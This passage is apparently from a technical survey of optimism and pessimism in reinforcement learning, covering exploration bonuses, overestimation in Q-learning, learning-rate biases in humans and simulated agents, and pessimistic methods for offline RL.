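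The constants in the simpler version are also far too large for practical use. In the same environment, over a million steps and with δ at 0.05, its bonus exceeds the cap until the agent has tried a state-action pair about 24,000 times, but the average pair gets only 20,000 tries.

UCRL2 puts the bias in the model and UCBVI puts it on the values, but the two approaches are closely related. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a broad class of confidence sets, planning in the best model in the set gives the same policy as planning in the estimated model with a suitable bonus. The bonus is the most an action's future value could rise if its transition probabilities moved within the set. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 10 with estimated probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state worth nothing, its future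 value is 3. If the set allows the 0.3 to be as high as 0.4, the bonus is 1. If both states were worth 10, the bonus would be zero, because the future value would be 10 whatever the probabilities were.

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the size of the bonus affects the chance of very large regret, which matters in uses such as health care. In UCBVI, the square of the bonus grows only logarithmically with the planned length of the run. They replaced the logarithm with a term proportional to K^α, where K is the number of episodes and α is a setting between 0 and 1. In the environment with 10 states, with K = 10,000 and a multiplier of 1 on that term, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the main term in their bound on expected regret about eight times larger. It also lowers their bound on the probability that the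 margins fail from about 2% to nearly zero. These are upper bounds, and actual regret may be much lower. But they suggest that a designer who fears a disastrous run should make the agent more optimistic than a designer who cares only about average regret should.

### H-UCRL: imaginary control over a robot

All of these algorithms keep a table of states, which is impossible for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Curi and colleagues developed H-UCRL for such systems. The agent learns a model, usually a group of neural networks, that predicts the next state and gives a margin of error for the prediction. Searching through every model within the margins would be intractable, so H-UCRL gives the planner an extra set of controls:

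next state = prediction + β × uncertainty × η

The planner chooses the robot's real actions together with η, a set of imaginary controls that pick the next state from within the model's margin of uncertainty. η can take any value from −1 to 1 for each dimension of the state, and β scales the width of the margin. If the model predicts that a push will swing a pendulum to between 80 and 100 degrees, the planner can choose 100. The robot carries out only the real actions. Where data are plentiful, the margin is narrow and η has almost no effect. An ordinary planner can solve this problem because it treats η as another control.

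The optimism depends on calibration. Curi and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the true next state lies within the margin for every state and action. The bias enters only when the planner picks the most favourable point inside that margin. Their regret bound contains factors that can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

In the pendulum task used to test H-UCRL, the agent earns a reward only by swinging the pendulum upright, and some versions penalize it for using the motor. Without a penalty, a greedy agent, approximate Thompson sampling and H-UCRL all succeeded, because random movement was enough to discover the swing. With the largest penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded. The other agents left the pendulum hanging, since small movements would have been penalized without earning a reward. H-UCRL also did better at making a simulated cheetah run and at a reaching task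 that gave a reward only near the target. In two robot-arm tasks with smoother rewards, all the methods did equally well, so optimism gave no advantage.

These results reverse the ranking from the chain experiments. Curi and colleagues believe the approximate posterior is the cause. Their version of Thompson sampling draws one of five networks and follows it for a whole episode, but each network may be optimistic in some regions and pessimistic in others, so perhaps none of them makes the full manoeuvre look worthwhile. H-UCRL can combine the optimistic parts because it needs reliable margins for only one step at a time. Assuming the best everywhere at once can therefore help when the posterior is crude, even though it is wasteful when an exact posterior is available.

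### Optimism in any finite class of environments

An agent can use optimism even if it cannot list or revisit states. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers an agent that knows only that its environment is one of a finite number of candidates. What happens next may depend on the whole history. In the simplest case, where nothing is random, the agent finds the candidate with the highest achievable value, follows the best policy for it, and discards it once an observation contradicts it. The agent then repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

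This agent provably acts optimally from some time on. There are finitely many candidates, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the chosen candidate correctly predicts every reward the agent receives, so the agent achieves the value that the candidate predicts. That value is the highest possible under any of the remaining candidates, and the true environment is one of them, so no policy could do better. The agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

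The theorem guarantees that, with ten candidates and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value falls short of the best achievable by more than 0.1 on at most about 460 steps. In random environments, the agent discards a candidate whose probability for the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any candidate gives. With ten candidates and z = 0.001, the agent has at least a 99.1% chance of eventually coming as close to optimal as one likes. Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents do not always achieve optimality in such classes, even if they give every candidate some weight.

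### Traps

"Optimal" in this theorem means optimal from the agent's present position. Suppose the earlier agent is in the room where staying is worth 2, and it has two candidate environments. In the first, the door leads to a reward of 1 a step forever, which is worth 10. In the second, the door locks behind the agent, and no action brings any reward again. An optimistic agent opens the door because it plans for the first environment. If the second is the true one, the theorem still holds, since no policy can now earn more than zero. Opening the door counts as only one bad step toward the limit on mistakes, even though the agent can never recover from it.

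The optimist would open the door even if its designer thought the trap 99% likely, which would give the door an expected value of 0.1. An R-MAX agent would also open it, and would never get the other four tries it needs to correct its model.

The regret bounds for UCRL2 and UCBVI rely on assumptions that avoid the problem. If an environment contains a trap, its diameter is infinite and UCRL2's bound gives no guarantee. UCBVI and the standard form of posterior sampling start afresh in every episode, so a trap can reduce reward only for the rest of that episode. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of the field assumes every state can be reached from every other. In such an environment, an agent can recover from any mistake.

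Cohen and colleagues ask what happens without that assumption, and consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop trying things. If it gave up on some course of action, it would fail in an environment that has looked exactly the same so far but would give nearly the maximum reward forever if the agent took that course next. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, and concludes that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

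The danger comes from requiring an agent to eventually act optimally in every possible environment. Inflated estimates are not the cause, because the theorem also covers Thompson sampling and agents that explore to gain information. The theorem gives no timescale, and it does not cover an agent whose designers can rule out some environments in advance.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who already knows the surroundings. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability that it hands over falls to zero in the long run. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing agents with a stronger guarantee. Mentee is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor eventually, and the mentor may never have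 tried the best option.

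## Raising or lowering the value estimates an agent learns from

R-MAX and UCBVI are designed to overestimate the value of actions so that the agent explores. Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, also overestimates action values, but unintentionally. Designers have worked for years to correct this error, and many now deliberately overcorrect, making the estimates too low.

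A Q-learning agent has no model of its environment. It stores a value for each action in each state, and after every step it moves the value of the action it just took a little towards a target:

reward + γ × (highest stored value in the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The error comes from taking the highest value. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the stored values contain independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. As with the ten slot machines that all paid 0.50, the action that looks best is the one with the highest error, and its stored value averages 1.54.

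The error then accumulates because each target includes the inflated value of the next state, which in turn includes the inflated value of the state after it. If new errors of this size arise at every step and γ is 0.9, the stored values end up too high by B, where B = 0.9 × (B + 1.54). Solving for B gives about 13.9, nine times the error from a single step.

### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs outside reinforcement learning. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the one that looks best should expect to be disappointed. A firm that funds the project with the highest estimated profit will on average earn less than the estimate, even if its analysts are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's simulation results, but still found that the expected disappointment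 is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart. Estimation errors then seldom change which option looks best.

Their remedy is to adjust every estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing them. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

average + w × (estimate − average)

where "average" is the mean of the true values under the prior, and w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Noisier estimates therefore move further towards the average, which is why statisticians call this shrinkage.

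Suppose ten options have true values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a variance of 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that option averages 1.09. Here w is ½, so the adjusted estimate also averages 1.09, which removes the disappointment. In general, an adjusted estimate is the average true value across all cases with the same data. The choice depends only on the data, so choosing the highest adjusted estimate introduces no further error.

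When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps their order and corrects only the value the chooser expects to get. When some are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option the chooser picks. For example, an estimate of 1.4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 0.7, while an estimate of 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 0.8 and becomes the higher of the two.

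The adjustment depends on an accurate prior. If all ten options are really worth 0 and the chooser assumes a prior variance of 1, the best one still looks worth 0.77. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and spread of the true values from the options themselves. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), its author's own paper took the same approach a year later. But a Q-learning agent usually has neither a prior over its action values nor a reliable estimate of the size of its errors, so designers have turned to cruder corrections.

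### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two separate sets of stored values. Each new experience updates one of them, picked at random. To compute a target, the agent uses one set to find the highest-valued action in the next state and the other set to value that action. With ten actions worth 0, the chosen action still looks worth 1.54 in the set used to choose it. But its error in the other set is independent of its error in the first, so its value there averages 0.

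When the actions differ in value, this method underestimates the value of the best one. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, again with standard normal errors. The set of estimates used to pick an action will choose the worse one 24% of the time, so the target averages 0.76 instead of 1. Ordinary Q-learning's target would average 1.20.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the original problem does not depend on random noise. They considered m equally good actions whose estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors. With ten actions and C = 1, that is a third. They also fitted curves to exact, noiseless values at a few points, and the highest curve still lay above the truth almost everywhere.

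They then examined DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image using a neural network instead of a table of values. The games are deterministic, so they add no noise of their own. In six games, DQN's estimates were consistently, and sometimes vastly, higher than the rewards its final policy earned. In the two most extreme cases, the scores fell when the overestimation began. A version with double Q-learning, which uses an older copy of the network to value the chosen action, had more accurate estimates and much higher scores in several games.

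Overestimation does no harm if it raises every value equally, since the best action still looks best. It can even help if it leads the agent to try actions worth investigating. But van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing it with optimism in the face of uncertainty. Unlike UCB1's bonus, the inflation in Q-learning arises while the agent updates its values, so an action with an inflated value can look both good and well tested. Trying that action again corrects only part of the error, because the agent's own inflated estimates may still make up most of the target.

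### Taking the lower of two estimates

Scott Fujimoto and colleagues went further in 2018 with clipped double Q-learning. They designed it for actor-critic agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. The agent trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in its targets. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, describe a general form of this rule:

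average of the critics − β × standard deviation of the critics

If two critics' estimates for an action are 10 and 6, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting β standard deviations from the average gives 6 when β = 1, which is the lower of the two estimates. A larger β makes the result more pessimistic, and a negative β would make it optimistic.

Taking the lower estimate overcorrects. In the example with ten worthless actions, if one critic picks the action and the agent uses the lower of the two critics' values for it, the estimate averages −0.05, whereas under double Q-learning it averages 0. With only one action, there is no overestimation to correct, but the lower of the two estimates is still 0.56 too low on average.

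Designers accept this because overestimates and underestimates affect training differently. An actor learns to choose actions that the critics overrate, and the inflated values then feed into the targets for earlier states. If the critics underrate an action, the actor mostly avoids it, so the error spreads less. But the agent may never correct that error, as happened to the greedy agent at the slot machines. The trade-off also changes when the data are fixed, because no new results can correct an overrated action.

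### When overestimation helps

In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small environment to test when each bias is useful. Every episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where eight actions all end the episode with the same average reward, plus or minus a random amount of up to 1. The paper's figures give that average as 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other, though its text gives 1 and −1. The agents took a random action a tenth of the time.

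When B was good, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest because it overestimated B's value and so visited B often. Double Q-learning underestimated B's value and settled on a worse policy. When B was bad, double Q-learning was fastest, but all the methods eventually found the best policy, so overestimation only slowed learning.

Lan and colleagues' own method lets the designer set the bias. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and uses the highest of those minimums in its target. With N = 1 it is ordinary Q-learning. They derived the bias for equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. For eight actions and no discounting, their formula gives the following values if τ stays the same:

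| Number of estimates | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ |
| 3 | +0.13τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ |

In practice, the estimates have to share the data, so each one gets noisier as N grows. Even so, the lowest of eight or more estimates varies less than a single estimate that uses all the data. Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin Q-learning on Mountain Car, a task in which an agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley. When they added a little noise to the rewards, all the methods did about equally well. With more noise, Maxmin Q-learning was the most stable, and at the highest noise level ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

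The small environment shows why no single N suits every task. The best N depends on whether the uncertain parts of the environment are good or bad, and the agent doesn't know that at the start. Lan and colleagues chose N separately for each of the seven games in their tests.

### Tuning the bias during training

Other designers have the agent adjust its pessimism as it learns. Nauman and colleagues describe two methods that do this by changing β in the formula above. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism treats a few values of β as the arms of a bandit and favours those that bring the most reward per episode. Generalized Pessimism Learning estimates how wrong the critics are and changes β to compensate. The bandit judges β directly by the reward the agent is trying to maximise, but it can choose only among the values its designer has listed.

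Nauman and colleagues compared these methods and clipped double Q-learning with techniques from outside reinforcement learning. They tested more than 60 versions of one actor-critic agent on 14 simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds for each version. Some versions used general network regularisation, which keeps any neural network's training stable. One example is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer. Other versions periodically reset the network's parameters and let it relearn from stored experience.

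Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Once an agent had regularisation or resets, adding pessimism often made it perform worse. Overestimation was still associated with poor performance, so the critics' errors mattered, but making the critics more accurate worked better than lowering the estimates of inaccurate ones. Shrinkage similarly removes the error at its source.

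The results varied by task. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism did well on the DeepMind Control Suite, one of the two sets of tasks. Clipped double Q-learning helped with walking and running in that suite but significantly hurt performance on MetaWorld, the other set, in which a robot arm handles objects. Layer normalisation did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. Nauman and colleagues tested only one basic algorithm, and only on tasks in which the agent receives measurements of its body and surroundings instead of camera images.

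Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) still use pessimism in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They subtract a random penalty from each of two critics' estimates, then take the lower result. The penalty tends to be larger where the critic is less certain. They also give uncertain estimates less weight in training. On eight simulated control tasks, they report results as good as or better than those of leading methods.

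Gao and colleagues also warn that too much pessimism can stop an agent from exploring. Their example has a familiar action worth 1 and an untried one worth 2, but they are wrong to claim that the penalty reverses their order. With their numbers, the adjusted values are 1.0 and 1.6, so the untried action still ranks higher. Its penalty is 0.5 and would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. The warning itself is sound, and it explains why designers in 2026 are still looking for the right amount of pessimism instead of adopting as much as possible. One new method is not enough to settle whether well-regularised agents need any pessimism.

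### Learning faster from good surprises

A designer can also raise an agent's estimates without bonuses or extra critics by making it learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Psychologists call this a positivity bias and have studied it mainly as a possible account of how people learn.

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the agent's current estimate of its average is Q. After a payout, the agent raises Q by a × (1 − Q). After a failure, it lowers Q by b × Q. The numbers a and b are its learning rates for good and bad surprises. The average change per trial is therefore

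p × a × (1 − Q) − (1 − p) × b × Q

The estimate comes to rest, apart from random fluctuations, where this average change is zero:

Q = a p / (a p + b (1 − p))

If a and b are equal, Q equals p and the estimate is correct. If a is four times b, the agent comes to value an option that pays 0.1 on average at 0.31, and one that pays 0.2 at 0.50, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.19. But it values options that pay 0.8 and 0.9 at 0.94 and 0.97, so their gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. Unlike an exploration bonus, this bias does not fade with more data.

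The order of the options never changes, so an agent that always picked the highest resting estimate would gain nothing. The bias matters to an agent that chooses noisily. Psychologists often assume that a person picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap))

where k is the precision of the choice. With k = 5 and accurate estimates, an agent picks the better of the two poor options 62% of the time. The positivity bias raises this to 72%. For the two rich options, it lowers the figure from 62% to 54%.

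Making the agent's choices less noisy would bring the same gain without biasing its estimates. If k rises from 5 to 9.6, an agent with accurate estimates also picks the better poor option 72% of the time, and does equally well with the rich options. So, as far as the resting estimates go, the bias helps only because it compensates for too much noise in the agent's choices.

### What simulated agents gain

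In 2013, Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer showed that agents with unequal learning rates can outperform unbiased ones even in simple bandit tasks where the payout rates never change. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, report that optimism helps in poor environments but fails in rich ones, where the estimates crowd together near their maximum. In 2022, Germain Lefebvre, Christopher Summerfield and Rafal Bogacz extended the idea to agents that also see what the rejected option would have paid. Their agents had a confirmation bias: they learned more from good news about the chosen option and from bad news about the other. This bias improved performance in a wide range of environments because it widened the gap between the two estimates, which offset the noise in the agents' choices.

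Bergerot and colleagues simulated groups of up to 20 agents that could see one another's choices and rewards. The biased agents learned three times as fast from evidence that confirmed their choice as from evidence against it. For an agent on its own, the formula above predicts that this bias widens the gap between the two options' estimated values from 0.20 to 0.31 in a poor environment, where the payout probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The bias narrows the gap to 0.15 in a mixed environment (0.4 and 0.6) and to 0.09 in a rich one (0.7 and 0.9). Consistent with this prediction, lone biased agents did better than unbiased ones in the simulations only in the poor environment.

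Larger groups gained from the bias in every environment, because some other agent was usually trying the rejected option and showing how often it failed. In the rich environment, after 1,000 trials, agents in unbiased pairs chose the better option with an average probability of 0.85. This fell to 0.69 when the agents learned nine times as fast from confirming news as from disconfirming news, and one member of a pair often did well while the other did badly. In groups of five, the probability was 0.95 with the milder bias, 0.87 with the strong one and 0.84 with none. On average, agents in the mixed and rich environments did best when they learned two to three times as fast from confirming news.

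Bergerot and colleagues fixed the noise in their agents' choices in advance. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) let that noise evolve along with the two learning rates. They simulated 1,000 agents over 200 generations, and in each generation replaced the worst 5% with copies of the best 5%. A positivity bias evolved in every run in six of the seven stable environments. In the richest environment, where the options paid off 45% and 95% of the time, the opposite bias evolved in 64% of runs. The positivity bias also failed to evolve reliably when the better and worse options swapped places very often.

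This result complicates the case against the bias, since these agents could have evolved more precise choice instead. The values at which the estimates settle do not explain it either, because in one environment, where the options paid off 25% and 75% of the time, a positivity bias narrows the gap between the two estimates. A likelier explanation is that learning periods were short, lasting only 20 trials in that environment. An agent that learns quickly from a payout and slowly from a failure settles on a good option early and keeps choosing it despite occasional failures. When Hoxha and colleagues shortened the periods to five trials, a stronger bias evolved. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) also found that more biased agents chose better in tasks where the options swapped payout rates, including one with rates of 80% and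 20%. The link was strongest in a task with lower rates, 40% and 10%.

### Whether people learn this way

Several experiments suggest people learn at unequal rates. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, people learned more from outcomes that favoured their current choice. *Asymmetric learning and adaptability to changes in relational structure during transitive inference* found that, in a task about ranking items, unequal rates fitted people's choices better than equal ones. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports that people gave relatively more weight to good feedback than to bad, however reliable the source, while the study's two Bayesian models predicted the reverse.

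But researchers have to infer learning rates from choices, and other ways of learning can lead to the same choices. For example, a person who tends to repeat earlier choices will also stay with an option after it fails. Hoxha and colleagues cite an analysis of nine datasets that found evidence of both this tendency and unequal learning rates.

Zhou, Guo and Yu (2020), in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, reanalysed the choices of 49 people with a Bayesian model that has no positivity bias. The model assumes that payout rates sometimes change, so its estimate for a neglected option drifts back towards a prior expectation. The fitted expectation averaged only 0.19, against a true average of 0.5, so neglected options looked worse and worse and people kept choosing the same option. This model fitted 40 of the 49 people better than a model with unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises.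 Zhou and colleagues then fitted the unequal-rate model to choices simulated from their own model. They found an average rate of 0.34 for good surprises and 0.11 for bad ones, although the simulated learners had no such bias.

A researcher's choice of starting estimate can create the same illusion. Many researchers assume that people begin by expecting a payout half the time. If someone expects very little, the first payouts surprise them more than the researcher assumes, and the fitted learning rate for good surprises comes out too high. In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, Ni, Sun and Li (2023) estimated each person's starting expectation from the data. It averaged 0.17 when people played for gains in the first experiment. With this correction, people in both experiments appeared to learn more from bad surprises than from good ones.

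Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure*, found a positivity bias in 113 students playing a card game, even after accounting for their tendency to repeat choices. The bias disappeared in a model whose learning rates changed with the size of recent surprises, though neither this model nor the one with fixed rates fitted every student best. The high-paying decks also brought large losses, and students with a stronger positivity bias earned less.

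People clearly repeat their choices more often than the outcomes justify. Unequal learning rates are one possible reason, but the evidence for them depends heavily on which other explanations a researcher allows for.

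## Offline reinforcement learning: underrating what the data does not cover

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or the logs of a recommendation system, so it can't correct an overrated option by trying it, as an online agent can. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that designers accept this limitation because, when patients or users are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build and an agent that experiments on real people can harm them.

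Underestimates also go uncorrected, but overestimates do more damage because the agent tends to pick options it has overestimated, as in Q-learning. An underestimate matters only if it leads the agent to pass over a better option.

The agent can't easily check its policy before using it, either. One method, importance sampling, reweights the logged runs by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them than the policy that collected them. Jiang and Xie show that its error can grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the log comes from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches a given fixed policy at every step. Estimating values state by state avoids this problem because many runs pass through the same states, but it works only if the data cover the states the policy would reach and the actions it would take there.

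### One trial against ten thousand

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If option A has averaged 0.60 over 10,000 trials and option B gave 1 in its only trial, a greedy agent picks B.

A pessimistic agent first subtracts a margin of error. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which also sets UCB1's bonus, the average of n payoffs lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(ln 40 / 2n), which comes to 0.014 for A and 1.36 for B. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.59 and −0.36, and the pessimist takes A. Since no option can average less than 0, B's bound says only that one trial proves very little. B would have to pay in each of its first 11 trials before the pessimist preferred it.

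A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior estimates B's value at 2/3 after one success and chooses B, despite calculating a 36% chance that B is worse than A. If the prior is right, B is worth 0.07 more than A on average, and a pessimistic agent misses that gain by choosing A.

How a Bayesian agent treats rarely tried options depends on its prior. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the best option always pays 0.50 and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If there are ten inferior options and the data contain one trial of each, the chance that at least one of them paid is 94%. The greedy agent then picks an option that paid, as does the Bayesian with the even prior, and both earn 0.25 less on average than the best option pays. A Bayesian whose prior for the rarely tried options was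 centred on 0.25, with the weight of four trials, would estimate the value of an option that paid at only 0.40 and stay with the best option. The pessimist also stays with the best option, without needing a prior.

More data of the same kind may not help the greedy agent. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best option supplies over 90% of the records and the greedy agent still loses nearly 0.3 on average. The pessimist's loss in such problems shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records.

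### Why the data need cover only a good policy

The pessimist's guarantee has a short proof. Suppose every option's average differs from its true mean by at most its penalty, and the agent picks the option with the highest score, defined as the average minus the penalty.

- The chosen option is worth at least its score, because its average is too high by at most its penalty.
- The chosen option's score is at least as high as the best option's score, because the agent chose it.
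- The best option's score is at least its true mean minus twice its penalty. Its average is too low by at most one penalty, and the score subtracts another.

The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best option. Xiao and colleagues call this inequality folklore and note that the proofs for upper confidence bounds use the same logic. A greedy agent's guarantee can be derived in the same way.

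| Rule | The loss is at most |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | twice the margin of the chosen option |
| Greedy | the margin of the chosen option plus the margin of the best option |
| Pessimistic | twice the margin of the best option |

The optimist's guarantee is useful online because choosing an option produces data about it, which shrinks its margin. Offline, that margin never shrinks, and the optimist may well choose an option with hardly any data. The pessimist's guarantee depends only on the data about the best option, so poor data about the others cannot weaken it.

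The pessimist's loss is at most 0.027 if A is the better option in the example. If B is better, the limit is 2.7, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. Both margins hold together with probability at least 90%. The proof also works with any other option in place of the best, so the agent does at least as well as each option, minus twice that option's penalty. Plentiful data on one good option are therefore enough to ensure a good result.

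### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this guarantee to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm is UCBVI with the sign of the bonus reversed. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state, and sets any negative result to 0. Because these penalties also lower the values of earlier states, the agent avoids familiar actions that lead towards unfamiliar states.

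Jin and colleagues divide the loss of any offline agent into three parts. The first, optimization error, disappears if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, comes from errors in the estimates along the path the best policy would follow. That path doesn't depend on the data, so there is no particular reason to expect the estimates along it to be too high or too low. The third, which they call spurious correlation, comes from errors along the path the agent's own policy follows. The agent chose that policy using the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to go where the estimates are too high.

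A large enough penalty removes the spurious correlation, because it stops the estimates from being too high anywhere. What remains is at most

2 × (the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet, on average, in the real environment)

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and the penalty at every step of the best path is 0.05. The agent then loses at most 1 out of a possible 10. If the data don't cover a crucial step on that path, the penalty there may be as large as the whole reward still to come, and the guarantee becomes useless.

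The theorem requires that, with high probability, the penalty exceeds the estimation error for every state and action at once. The data need not cover everything, and the learned policy need not resemble the one that produced the data. The policy that collected the data may even have changed along the way, as long as the rewards and next states came from the same environment. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, Jin and colleagues give an explicit penalty and show that the loss is the lowest possible in a worst-case sense, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

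### How the quality of the data changes the result

To measure coverage, Rashidinejad and colleagues divide how often the best policy would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data. They call the largest of these ratios C*. It equals 1 if the data came from the best policy. In a bandit problem, it is 1 divided by the best option's share of the records, so a share of 10% gives a C* of 10. Much of the earlier theory required a similar ratio to be small for every policy, including bad ones.

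In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. With S possible situations, the pessimist's average loss is at most about

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose there are 10 situations and 10,000 records. When C* is 2, the formula gives about 0.033. When C* is 1, the first term vanishes and it gives 0.001. All that remains then is the chance of meeting a situation that the data never showed. Near-expert data therefore bring a faster rate of improvement, since doubling the data halves the loss, whereas otherwise this takes four times as much data. The agent doesn't need to know C* to benefit, and no other method can guarantee a loss of a lower order.

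The paper's abstract claims this faster rate for plain bandits too, but its theorem for them gives only the 1/√N rate. In that setting, if the best option supplies more than half of the records, an agent can do far better by ignoring the rewards and copying the most frequent choice. With a share of 80% and 100 records, its expected loss is at most about two parts in ten billion. If the best option's share is below half, copying can fail completely.

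A pessimistic agent with a very large penalty also copies the most frequent choice, while one with no penalty acts greedily. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single penalty setting is optimal for plain bandits in both regimes. The right amount of pessimism depends on who produced the data, which the agent may not know.

### Conservative Q-learning

Penalties based on counts are of little use to a robot, whose exact position almost never recurs. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, gets around this by building the pessimism into training. For every state in the data, it adds a term to the quantity that the network tries to minimise:

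ln(sum of e^Q over all actions) − Q of the recorded action

Suppose the recorded action has a stored value, Q, of 5, and the only alternative, which never appears in the data, has a value of 8. Training pushes the alternative's value down and the recorded action's value up, each with a strength of 0.95. If the alternative's value were 2, the strength would be only 0.05. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the unsupported values that the agent would otherwise act on, and the designer doesn't have to estimate uncertainty. The ordinary Q-learning update counteracts this push and keeps the values tied to the rewards in the data.

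Conservative Q-learning became popular with practitioners, but newer methods now score higher. A standard set of 12 datasets records three simulated robots learning to run, hop or walk. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 61.6 for conservative Q-learning and 83.6 for VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025. Conservative Q-learning scores between 95 and 109 when the data include expert runs, but only about 5 with the hopping and walking robots when the data come from random actions.

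### Whether pessimism is the best rule for fixed data

Jin and colleagues call their agent's policy the "best effort" that the data allow. Xiao and colleagues challenge such claims with their finding that, in bandits, optimistic and greedy rules also come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. The common limit for all three rules is

12 × √(ln(k/δ) / n)

where k is the number of options, n is the number of trials of the least-tried option, and δ is a small error probability. The worst case has to allow for the possibility that the least-tried option is the best one, and then pessimism offers no protection.

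Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce a winner either. Suppose there are two options, and the first is better in one problem while the second is better in its mirror image. A rule that favours the first option makes fewer mistakes in the first problem and more in the second. An online agent could gather evidence about which problem it faces, but an offline agent can't collect more data. Xiao and colleagues proved that for every rule, there are problems in which it does arbitrarily worse than another rule that is also near-optimal in the worst case.

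A further criterion favors pessimism over the greedy and optimistic rules. It divides the regret in each problem by the problem's difficulty, measured as the expected error in estimating the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it exceeds any such limit on some sequences of datasets.

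As an argument for pessimism, this is close to circular. A pessimistic agent does badly when the data contain few trials of the best option. That option's value is then also hard to estimate, so the criterion gives less weight to exactly the cases where pessimism fails. A criterion based on the difficulty of estimating the worse options would instead give less weight to the cases where optimism fails. Xiao and colleagues claim only to have characterised when pessimism is beneficial.

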